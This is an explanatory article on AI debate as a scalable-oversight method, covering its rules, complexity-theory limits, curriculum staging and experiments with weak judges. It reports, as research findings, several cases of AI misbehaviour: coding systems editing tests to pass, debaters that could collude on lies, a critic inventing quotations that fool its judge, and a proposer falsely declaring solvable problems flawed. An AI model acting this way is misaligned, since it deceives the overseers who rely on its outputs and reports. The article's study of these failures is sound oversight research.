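# Staged training for AI debate: starting with short arguments and lengthening them as debaters improve

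## What is AI debate, and what could be made easier at the start?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot reliably check. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a weaker judge picks the winner, and the verdict serves as the reward for training both systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere have since worked on it. It remains a research method. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI lab using this kind of protocol in production.

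Debate is a method of scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways a weaker supervisor can correctly reward or check a stronger AI system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that people may be unable to judge either a superhuman system's behaviour or the justification it offers. Debate uses a second, equally capable system to look for faults in the first.

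### Why a supervisor may be unable to judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei sort tasks by what a person can do with them. A person can perform some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and a system can learn these by imitation. A person cannot do a backflip as a robot would but can recognise a good one, so approval can serve as the reward. On harder tasks, approval fails too, because the person finds an answer plausible and misses a subtle flaw. Somebody has to point the flaw out, and the objection may contain a flaw of its own.

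*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists bias, missing knowledge and limited capacity among the reasons a person might miss a flaw. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law, and designing the best transit system takes more computation than anyone can do unaided. The amount of information can also be an obstacle. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), Irving imagined a model that reaches a conclusion by analysing 100 terabytes of data. Even an honest account of its reasons would be far too long to read, so a person needs to see the part that matters most for checking the answer.

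These mistakes matter because training reinforces whatever earns reward. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of coding systems that edit the tests to always pass instead of solving the problem. A supervisor who looks only at the test results will reward this cheating.

### The rules of the game

The 2018 version of debate has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
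3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debaters choose their own sides, so neither has to defend an answer it considers false. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the method, compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

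The zero-sum rule gives each debater a reason to expose the other's lies, because only one can win. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but the designers have no prior definition of honesty on which to base such a reward. The two systems could therefore collude on statements that sound consistent but are both lies.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds for a given judge and set of questions, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Whether it holds is an empirical question, as they acknowledge.

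In many later experiments, one side, the proposer, gives and defends an answer, and the other, the critic, attacks it. In one version, used in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer if it finds the answer correct. Both sides can then win or both can lose, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

### How a verdict trains a model

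In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In debate, the score comes from the judge's verdict.

In self-play, copies of one model play both sides of a game, which is how some systems learned Go. Self-play is especially important in debate because a proposer much stronger than its critic might tell lies that the critic cannot refute. Using the same model on both sides keeps them roughly matched.

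A frozen judge is a judge model that does not change while the debaters train, which lets experimenters see how the debaters adapt to it. Designers may well choose not to freeze a judge that stands in for people. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that people need not read every debate, because a model can learn to imitate their verdicts. That model would need updating as the debates improve.

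*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, combines all three ingredients. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge and votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards from both roles are then used to update the same model. The judge never sees the answer key, which the experimenters reserve for measuring whether accuracy rises.

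AI debate is useful because training a model on debate verdicts for a long time teaches it to give answers that survive attack. Irving and colleagues note that one can then skip the debate at test time, stopping after step 2, when the model has stated its answer. People new to the idea often imagine putting a question to two chatbots, reading the exchange and believing the winner. Barnes was clear that a single debate of this kind gives no particular reason to trust the answer, since the losing side may just have argued badly.

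Users can still run debates at that point for more assurance. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving suggested letting the model play perhaps a thousand debates on one question to see which answer tends to win, or having the user judge a few of them. These inference-time debates don't change the model.

Only experiments that train debaters can show what the debaters learn. Elasky and colleagues trained no models. They tested whether a critic helps a weak judge label answers correctly, which measures the quality of the reward before any debater has learned to exploit it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train its debaters, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points.

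### What a curriculum could stage

A staged curriculum is a sequence of training periods in which debates grow longer or questions harder as the debaters improve. There are at least six settings designers could adjust to make the early periods easier, and these are easy to confuse.

The most obvious way to make early debates easier is to use fewer turns, where a turn is one statement by one debater. Kenton and colleagues compare three formats. In the first, the proposer's solution goes straight to the judge. The second adds a critique, and the third adds the proposer's rebuttal, for three turns in all.

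Depth is the number of times the debaters split a disputed claim into smaller claims before the judge checks one. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with counting primes. The proposer states how many primes there are up to some large number, and how many of those fall in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and the critic says which. The proposer splits that half again, and so on down to a single number, which the judge checks. For a range of a million, this takes about twenty splits. Every split needs a statement from each side, so a deep debate is also long. But debaters can also trade rebuttals over one claim for ten turns without splitting it, which makes the debate longer but no deeper.

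How hard a question is depends on who is answering it. Elasky and colleagues measured how often each of their models could solve the tasks alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5%. The gap was much smaller on programming problems, where the debater in one pair of Qwen models solved 73.7% and the judge 65.2%. A curriculum that orders questions by how hard the debater finds them could therefore look quite different from one based on how hard the judge finds them. The judge's score is also only a rough guide to how hard a question is to judge, because a judge that cannot find the right answer may still recognise it.

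Experimenters can also vary how much material they hide from the judge. In 2018 no language model could plausibly reason better than a human judge, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge. Both debaters saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of games with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Revealing more pixels makes the judge's job easier without changing the question. But each pixel is also a turn in this game, so comparing the four-pixel and six-pixel results doesn't show whether the extra evidence or the extra turns made the difference.

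The length of each statement also matters, because a debate with few turns can still run to many pages. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text.

The last setting is the judge's strength. Training could begin with a judge nearly as able as the debaters and keep that judge as they improve, which is roughly what happens by default when the judge is frozen. Designers could also use a different judge at each stage.

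A line of argument is short and simple if it has few turns and little depth, even when the question is hard. Irving gave the Future of Life Institute the example of two debaters who each write a book of several hundred pages on metaethics. Few people could judge such a book as a whole, but if one of the books contains a malicious argument, the other debater needs only to point to the passage, and a very short debate may settle the matter. A plain question can need a longer debate. If the question is the average height of everyone in the world, the two sides in the basic form of debate would have to split the population in half repeatedly until they reached one person, which takes about 33 splits for eight billion people.

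### Start hard, or start short?

Must debate training begin with questions too hard for the judge, or can it begin with short, simple arguments and lengthen them as the debaters improve?

The case for hard questions is that debate adds little on easy ones. If the judge can already tell a right answer from a wrong one, the verdict should be the same without a critic, and the debaters don't practice the task debate is meant for. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* similarly argues that in experiments with human debaters, the judge should not know the answer upfront and the debaters must know more than the judge, since otherwise asking directly is enough.

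Training could start with short debates because a beginner would have less to learn. A two-turn debate has fewer ways to go wrong than a twenty-turn one, and its verdict bears more directly on each statement. Researchers can also inspect a short debate and find out why it failed. Irving came close to this view in 2019, when he told the Future of Life Institute that researchers could do shallow debates first "and then work up over time." However, he was talking about what the language models of the day could manage, and did not propose a schedule for training a single model.

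The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns the difficulty of the question and the other the length of the argument. The rules allow a designer to start with two-turn debates on questions the judge cannot answer. It is less clear whether skill learned in those debates would carry over to longer ones, and comparing formats does not settle this. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, compare separate two-turn and three-turn setups. Their results can show what a third turn adds, but not how a model trained on two turns would do when given a third.

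## What can a debate of a given length settle?

A debate can be far shorter than the full case for an answer because it follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments about a question as a tree, in which each statement branches into the other side's possible replies. The reason an answer is correct may depend on the whole tree, which is too large to show to a person, but the debaters take only one path through it. At each turn, one debater picks the branch that most helps its own side, so if both choose well, the end of the path is evidence about the branches they didn't take.

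Similarly, the right opening move in Go depends on every possible continuation, and an amateur cannot evaluate the moves of professionals. But they can watch two professionals play a single game, count the score and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

For this to work, refuting one point has to be enough to win. Competitive debaters lose marks when they leave an argument unanswered, so their debates spread out over many points. In AI debate, a side that makes two claims should lose if its opponent shows that one is misleading, even if the other still sounds convincing. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find this odd and need explicit instructions. The rule also doesn't suit a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, which can survive the loss of one piece. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, and that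 an opponent may attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

### What each extra turn adds

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to work out what longer debates can do in principle. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs true or false. H is fast, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. The proposer, Alice, tries to get H to output true, and the critic, Bob, tries to get it to output false. Both have unlimited computing power.

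In a debate with no turns, the judge H answers the question q alone, giving the answer H(q). The questions H can answer this way make up the class P, the problems a computer can solve quickly.

With one turn, Alice supplies a statement x and the judge checks it. The formula becomes ∃x H(q, x), where ∃x means "there is an x such that". A debate of this length can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. For example, filling in a large sudoku grid may take a long search, but a completed grid is quick to check.

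With two turns, Bob can reply with a statement y, and the formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀y means "for all y". Alice wins only if the judge accepts x whatever Bob replies. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and the judge can tell which of any two destinations is better. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins. She can therefore win only by naming the best, so two turns are enough to find it among thousands.

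Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all".

| Turns | Formula | Complexity class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-turn games |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) | ΣₙP | n-turn games |
| Polynomially many | The same, with n growing with the length of q | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

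P and the classes ΣₙP are the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Each level contains the ones below it, because the judge can always ignore an extra turn. Most complexity theorists believe that each level is strictly larger than the one below it, though nobody has proved this.

PSPACE contains the whole ladder. It consists of the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of moves, and simulating a physical process for an enormous number of steps, as long as the description of each step stays small. To settle every problem in PSPACE, debates need a number of turns that can grow with the length of the question. A curriculum that never went beyond ten turns would stay on level ten, however long the training lasted.

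Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and do not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. The formulas assume that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. Debaters at the start of training are far from perfect. The ladder therefore gives an upper limit on what debaters could learn from a stage of n turns, and in practice they may learn much less.

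### Counting the primes up to 16

The prime-counting debate shows what the debaters use their turns for. Suppose the judge can add small numbers and test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test sixteen. Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, but there are only six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. As before, Alice gives a count for each half and Bob picks the half to dispute.

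| Split | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | Neither is prime | 15 |

After four splits, the judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and gives the win to Bob. The judge has checked four small sums and one number.

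Putting the extra prime somewhere else would not have helped Alice. Her counts for the two halves have to add up to the disputed total, or the judge will notice, so if the total is false, at least one of the counts is also false and Bob can challenge it. If Alice had given the true total of six, Bob would have had no winning reply, because every path would have ended at a number Alice had described correctly.

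Each split halves the range, so the number of splits needed is the base-2 logarithm of the range. A range of 16 numbers takes four splits, or eight turns if each side makes one statement per split. Doubling the range adds one split, which is two more turns.

If the rules had ended this debate after two splits, Alice would still be claiming that there are two primes from 13 to 16, and Bob would still be denying it. A judge who can test four numbers could settle the dispute, but one who can test only one number would have to guess. In general, a judge who can test m numbers out of a range of N needs log₂(N/m) splits, so whether a debate is too short depends on the judge as well as the question.

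The splits also have to be clear. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, gives an example in which the dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Two rounds later the claim has shrunk to "2 primes that are between 5 and 10". This is true if the range includes 5, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but false if it doesn't, since only 7 is left. The honest debater had already asked an earlier copy of the opponent what "between" meant and could hold the opponent to the answer, which excluded 5. Without this technique, called cross-examination, a debater can use up a short debate by changing the meaning of a claim whenever the other side attacks it.

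### Questions with a minimum depth

Statistical questions, such as the average height of everyone in the world, have the same structure as the prime count. Irving and colleagues conclude that these questions require a debate of at least logarithmic depth, even when the statistic is as simple as a mean. The debaters must also be able to compute the statistic for every subset that comes up and describe each subset in a way the judge can follow.

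Finding the best vacation doesn't need such depth, although it also involves a large collection. Bob can refute a bad answer by naming one better destination, whereas a false average is compatible with any one person's height. Irving and colleagues compare debate on the vacation question with amplification, a related proposal in which a person breaks a question into subquestions for a model to answer. Basic amplification has to narrow down the destinations in rounds, and the number of rounds grows as the logarithm of the number of destinations. Debate takes two turns because the opponent can immediately name the best counterexample.

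The minimum depth of a statistical question also depends on how much each statement can contain. If Alice gave counts for a hundred parts of the range instead of two, a million numbers would take three splits instead of twenty. The judge would then have to check that a hundred counts add up, or rely on Bob to point out a mistake.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) takes this trade to its limit. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debate takes two turns if each statement counts as one turn, however long it is. To count the primes up to 16, Alice could list all sixteen numbers with a running total, and Bob would point to the entry for 15 if she had wrongly counted it as prime.

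The judge reads very little of this. For a computation of s steps, where each step combines two bits into one, the judge needs about log₂(s) bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. If the answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge must read at least about log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. This is because the judge must be able to reach every input bit, and a judge who reads k bits one at a time, using each to decide where to look next, can reach fewer than 2^k different places. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that on the order of log₂(n) readings are enough for everything a polynomially long debate can decide. Even a judge who picks places at random, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, needs at least log₂(n) − 3 readings when the answer depends on every bit.

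In these results, a long transcript does not require the judge to read much. If this held for real debates, saving the judge's time would be a weak reason to keep them short, since a judge could decide a very long debate by reading twenty bits of it. But the debaters would still have to write the whole transcript, and the results assume that Bob can always find the wrong step, which is not true for obfuscated arguments. Whether debates between language models show the same logarithmic pattern is an acknowledged open question.

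Adding turns cannot settle some questions. Suppose the debaters disagree about a long computation whose state at any moment is too large to fit in the transcript. To split the computation in half, one debater has to describe the state at the midpoint, but can do so only vaguely. Barnes and colleagues point out that one reading of this description may fit the first half and another the second, while no reading fits both. The honest debater then cannot tell which half to attack. Their remedy is cross-examination, which in theory lets debate settle problems beyond PSPACE.

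An approximate answer can also take a much shorter debate than an exact one. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists, one on each side, submit four historical examples each, at the same time. The politician can check the examples, but both sides always have at least four, so the examples alone don't show which side has more. To find out, the politician can announce in advance a random ranking of all possible sets of four, with the higher-ranked submission winning. The side with more examples can form more sets, so it is more likely to have the higher-ranked one and win.

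In the illustration, one side has 32 examples and the other has 8. The first can form 35,960 sets of four and the second only 70, so under this rule the wrong side would win about 0.2% of the time. If the examples were split 21 to 19, the wrong side would win about 39% of the time. A single exchange can therefore settle a lopsided statistical question, but close ones need longer debates. A human judge would not rank millions of sets, so the example shows what is possible in principle rather than how to run a debate.

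### What a debate cut short rewards

Irving and colleagues' vacation example shows what goes wrong when a debate ends too early. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which the judge favours because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali is ahead again.

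Suppose Bob is right about the passport and there is nothing more to say against Bali. A four-turn debate then rewards the correct answer. A three-turn debate rewards Alaska, and training on many such debates would teach the proposer to raise objections that the critic could answer if it had another turn. A two-turn debate rewards Bali, but only by luck, because the judge has not thought of the passport. If expedited service did not exist, the two-turn debate would reward the wrong answer and the three-turn debate the right one.

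The judge's confidence does not indicate when a debate should stop. After the second statement, the judge may have thought Bali was obviously correct. Irving and colleagues therefore let the debate run until one debater resigns because they see no further statement that would change the judge's mind. Any curriculum stage that caps the number of turns overrides this rule.

Barnes and colleagues set a depth limit on their debates. Under their rules, if a debate ends before the limit because nobody is contesting an objection any more, the judge should assume that further objections would probably have failed. If it ends at the limit, the judge has no reason to assume this and has to decide whether the last objection was a good one. In a stage with very short debates, most will end at the limit, so the judge can infer little from a debater's silence.

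Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, work out how large the error can be. In their model, a list of features describes the world, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. In each round, each debater reveals one feature. The judge knows how likely each feature is and updates correctly on what the debaters reveal. If the answer depends on N features, N rounds are enough, because either debater can reveal them all without help. If it depends on N + 1, the error after N rounds can be as large as the scale allows. In one example, the question is whether all the relevant features have the value 1. If they do, the honest debater has to reveal them all to prove it, while the dishonest debater only has to avoid revealing any. In another example, the question is whether the number of relevant features with the value 1 is odd or even. If each feature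 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge considers both answers equally likely, an error of half the scale, until the debaters reveal the last relevant feature.

The same question can also make a judge swing from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. This happens when features rarely have the value 1 but the debaters keep revealing ones, because after every statement the judge is confident that no more are coming. Kovařík and Carey also describe a stalling tactic in which a dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, and the honest debater has to use a round to give the solution. The passport objection has this form. With enough such problems, the dishonest debater can use up the remaining rounds.

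Their debaters can reveal single features but cannot make claims about groups of them, so their minimum lengths are much longer than those in the prime-counting game. With 16 features, their rules need 16 rounds to settle whether the number of ones is odd. If Alice could state the answer for each half of the list and Bob could dispute one half, four splits would be enough. Before concluding that a question needs long debates, a designer should check whether better rules would shorten them.

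A limit on turns can also favour answers that are easy to defend briefly. A debater can show in one statement that a program runs fast, but may need many to show that its design will be easy to maintain. If training uses only short debates, it will push the model towards fast programs even when the user would prefer well-designed ones.

### Who speaks last

When the proposer opens and the debaters alternate, the critic speaks last if the number of turns is even, and the proposer speaks last if it is odd. This is harmless for the error-free judge of the complexity ladder, because a false final statement never fools H. In the vacation example, however, the judge sided with whoever had just spoken.

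In the digit experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018, moving second helped even though the players used no rhetoric. With six pixels and a liar who had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest player won 90.4% of games when moving second and 87.4% when moving first. When the liar did not have to commit, the figures were 81.5% and 67.4%. The commitment cut the advantage of moving second from about 14 percentage points to 3, so how much the last word matters depends heavily on the other rules. In debates between language models, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and let the critic speak last. The critic learned to invent quotations from the proposer's solution, and the judge often believed them.

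Irving and colleagues suggest three remedies. The debaters could speak at the same time, as they do in the rules of Barnes and colleagues. They could debate the same question twice with the order reversed, which would double the judge's work. Or the judge could give one side extra points, as Go players do to offset the advantage of moving first, though it is not clear how a human judge would score a debate precisely enough for this.

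Kovařík and Carey treat an advantage from speaking order as a warning sign. In their model, the order changes the payoffs only when the debaters can defend different answers equally well, so if reversing it makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. When one side has to propose a solution before the other can criticise it, a designer can't just reverse the order, but can add a turn so that the other side speaks last and see whether the verdict changes.

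When a curriculum lengthens debates from two turns to three, the proposer gets both a longer argument and the last word. If accuracy changes, the designer will not know which was responsible. Going from two turns to four keeps the last word with the critic, so a change in accuracy is easier to attribute to length.

### Rewarding a debater who proves that the limit is too short

Whatever the length limit, some questions will be too deep to settle. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a debater who admits this and successfully argues that the admission is justified. Without the second requirement, a debater could claim ignorance on every question. In a debate about where to go on vacation, for example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob could answer by naming an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets.

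In a formal game, the debaters can test whether a debate is long enough to settle a question by playing. Suppose they disagree about who would win a board game, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice claims that the game will last too long to decide within the limit. They play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice's claim is rejected. Otherwise, it is accepted.

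Irving and colleagues also give a smaller example, in which two players, Max and Min, move through a tree with a number at the end of each path. Max wants to finish on a high number and Min on a low one. The value of the tree is the number they reach when both play perfectly. The players debate whether this value is at most 4, but they may make only two moves, and some paths take three.

In one tree, Min can always steer to a 4 or a 2 within two moves. This proves the claim that the value is at most 4, despite the longer paths, so a plea of ignorance fails. In the other tree, the value is 5, but showing this takes three moves. Max moves towards the long path. Min can then go to a 10, which does not help to prove the claim, or stay on the path, in which case the two moves run out before the players reach a number. Max has shown that two moves cannot settle the question. The claim is false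 in the full tree, but the correct verdict for a two-move debate is that the question remains open.

In a staged curriculum, the right answer can therefore change from one stage to the next. A model that was rewarded for answering "I don't know" in the two-move stage should argue in the three-move stage that the claim is false. The designer would have to tell the model the current move limit, or it may keep answering "I don't know" after the reason for doing so is gone. No experiment has tested this.

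Debaters may also learn to plead ignorance too often. Debate would be useless if the best strategy were to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Irving and colleagues note that designers would notice if the proposer pleaded ignorance so often that debates stopped producing answers, but may not know whether a particular plea was justified if the critic cannot refute it.

Kenton and colleagues saw something close to a false plea. When they trained the proposer without a critic, it learned to declare some problems flawed, even though they had told it in the prompt that all the problems were solvable. The judge often rewarded this. When trained with a critic, the proposer still occasionally declared problems flawed. In preliminary runs they also allowed draws, which worked no better than training without a critic. Allowing draws is a weaker rule than the one Irving and colleagues propose,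 because neither side has to prove that the question is beyond the limit, but the result is still a reason to test a rule like Irving's before relying on it.

### Matching questions to the length of a stage

The first condition for a staged curriculum is that each stage uses only questions that debates of its length can settle. A debate can settle a question if the side with the true answer can win within the length limit, whatever the other side does, with the judge used at that stage. The designer can leave other questions for a later stage or reward a proof that the limit is too short. Training on those questions as if the verdicts were reliable would reward whatever looked best when the debate reached its limit.

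A designer can calculate how long a debate needs to be if the question is artificial. For example, if debaters are counting the primes in a range and the judge can test one number, a stage that allows two splits of the range can settle counts for up to four numbers. For questions about medicine or metaethics, nobody knows the minimum length in advance, so the designer has to look for signs that a debate ended too soon. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If the judge is still changing sides over the last few statements, the debate has not settled the question. A designer could also let a sample of debates run for two more turns and count how many verdicts change. A steady verdict is weaker evidence that a debate was long enough, since both debaters may have missed the same objection.

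Kovařík and Carey give one case in which stopping early is provably safe. Suppose each argument is an independent piece of evidence and each debater presents the strongest ones first. Each argument then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds the judge gives to an answer), and the debater who is behind has nothing stronger left than its latest argument. If that argument moved the log-odds by 0.5 and the debater has four turns left, it can gain at most 2 more. If it is behind by 3, the debate can end without changing the result. This rule might suit a comparison of two cars by their advantages and drawbacks, but not the vacation debate, where the remark about expedited passports matters only because it cancels an earlier objection.

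The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it guarantees that the honest side has a winning line of argument, but a debater early in training may not find it. The condition also doesn't require the question to be easy for the judge. In the prime-counting example, the judge could not have counted the primes up to 16 without help, but could settle the dispute after eight short turns.

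## Must training begin with questions the judge cannot answer?

Even a two-turn debate can be about an easy or hard question, so the designer has to decide how hard the early questions should be for the judge.

### The case for hard questions

Suppose a proposer states that 347 + 586 is 923, and the judge can add. The judge gets 933 and rejects the answer. The critic wins whether it points to the forgotten carry or writes nonsense. Reinforcement learning can favour one critique over another only if they earn different rewards, so the critic learns nothing about finding flaws or explaining them. The proposer does learn to add, but it would have learned that from the judge's verdicts without a critic.

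Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) raise this problem for language model judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A judge that can answer from its own knowledge may ignore the debate, and its verdicts then do little to improve the debaters. They recommend training on hard questions with known answers and plausible wrong alternatives, where the complete argument for the truth is too long to fit in a debate.

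Easy questions can also hide failures. A judge who can add will not fall for a false argument about a sum, so the designer doesn't find out whether the argument would have fooled a judge who can't. The debaters may learn only that lying fails when the judge can check, and start lying on questions where the judge can't.

### The case for easy questions

When questions are far beyond the judge's ability, many verdicts will be wrong, and training will reward the wrong side. Accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one. As Elasky and colleagues point out, the first error teaches the proposer that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

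In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how many wrong rewards training can tolerate, though without debate. They trained Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph problems, and replaced some of the correct answers in the key with the model's own most common wrong answers. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most combinations of model and subject did about as well as with a fully correct key. At 50%, performance dropped for Llama on mathematics and science and for Qwen on graph problems. Qwen still improved on mathematics and science at 70%.

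These figures are probably too optimistic for debate. The corrupted share stayed fixed throughout training, but in debate the share of wrong verdicts can grow as debaters discover arguments that fool the judge. Rahman and colleagues also tried removing the answer key and rewarding models for agreeing with their own majority answer or for being confident. Majority voting improved only the models specialised in mathematics, and rewarding confidence made performance collapse in every setting.

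The debaters also need questions they can sometimes get right. Rahman and colleagues gave each model sixteen attempts at every problem and kept only the problems it solved at least once but not every time. Their training algorithm scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all sixteen attempts fail. The same would happen in debate if the critic never found the flaw. This is a reason to start with questions that are easy for the debaters, whether or not the judge can answer them.

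If experimenters have an answer key that the judge doesn't, they can count the judge's errors even on very hard questions. The need to know which verdicts are wrong is therefore not a reason to use easy questions.

### A window of useful difficulty

A question is useful for training debaters if the verdict depends on how good their arguments are. The judge must often be wrong alone, or there is no room for improvement. The judge must also be able to use what the debaters say, for instance by confirming a flaw once the critic points it out. Every critique of a wrong answer wins if the question is too easy, but when it is too hard the judge cannot tell true objections from false ones, and the reward depends on style or luck.

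The vacation question falls inside this window because the judge could not have done the search but can tell that the critic's counterexample is better. Experimenters have to measure whether real judges can use a critique this way.

### Testing the window on code, logic and mathematics

Elasky and colleagues paired strong debaters with weaker judges from the same model family. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposer's whole answer, then decided whether the answer was correct. They used 976 competitive programming problems, where a correct program passes hidden tests, and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the output has to match exactly. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added competition mathematics.

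They compared four formats:

- **Answer only:** the judge sees the proposer's answer and nothing else.
- **Consultancy:** the proposer also defends its answer, with no critic.
- **Answer and critique:** a critic says whether it agrees with the answer, and why.
- **Full debate:** both sides then add rebuttals.

Their measure, macro-F1, accounts for both kinds of error. For the label "correct", precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 37.8 out of 100.

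| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
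| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on both logic pairings and on code with the stronger Qwen pair. On the other two code pairings, debate made no measurable difference. The stronger Qwen pair's gain on code fell to 7.3 points when the judge received a simpler prompt.

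Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. Opus 4.5 was an exception. It tended to reject correct puzzle solutions when it saw only the answer, and adding a critique made it accept 33 percentage points more of them.

On the mathematics questions, debate beat consultancy by about 15 points for the stronger Qwen pair and 6 for gpt-oss. But consultancy had made both judges less accurate than when they saw only the answer, because the proposer's defence persuaded them to accept wrong answers. Compared with that answer-only baseline, debate gained about 5 points for Qwen and nothing for gpt-oss. A designer should therefore make both comparisons before concluding that a set of questions falls inside the window.

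Julian Michael, lead author of the 2023 study, objected in the online discussion that macro-F1 might favour debate only because judges accept answers more readily in consultancy. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated the score of a judge that guessed at random but accepted answers as often as the real one. For the stronger Qwen pair on code, the difference in acceptance rates accounted for about 1 of the 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points on that pairing and by almost 11 on each logic pairing.

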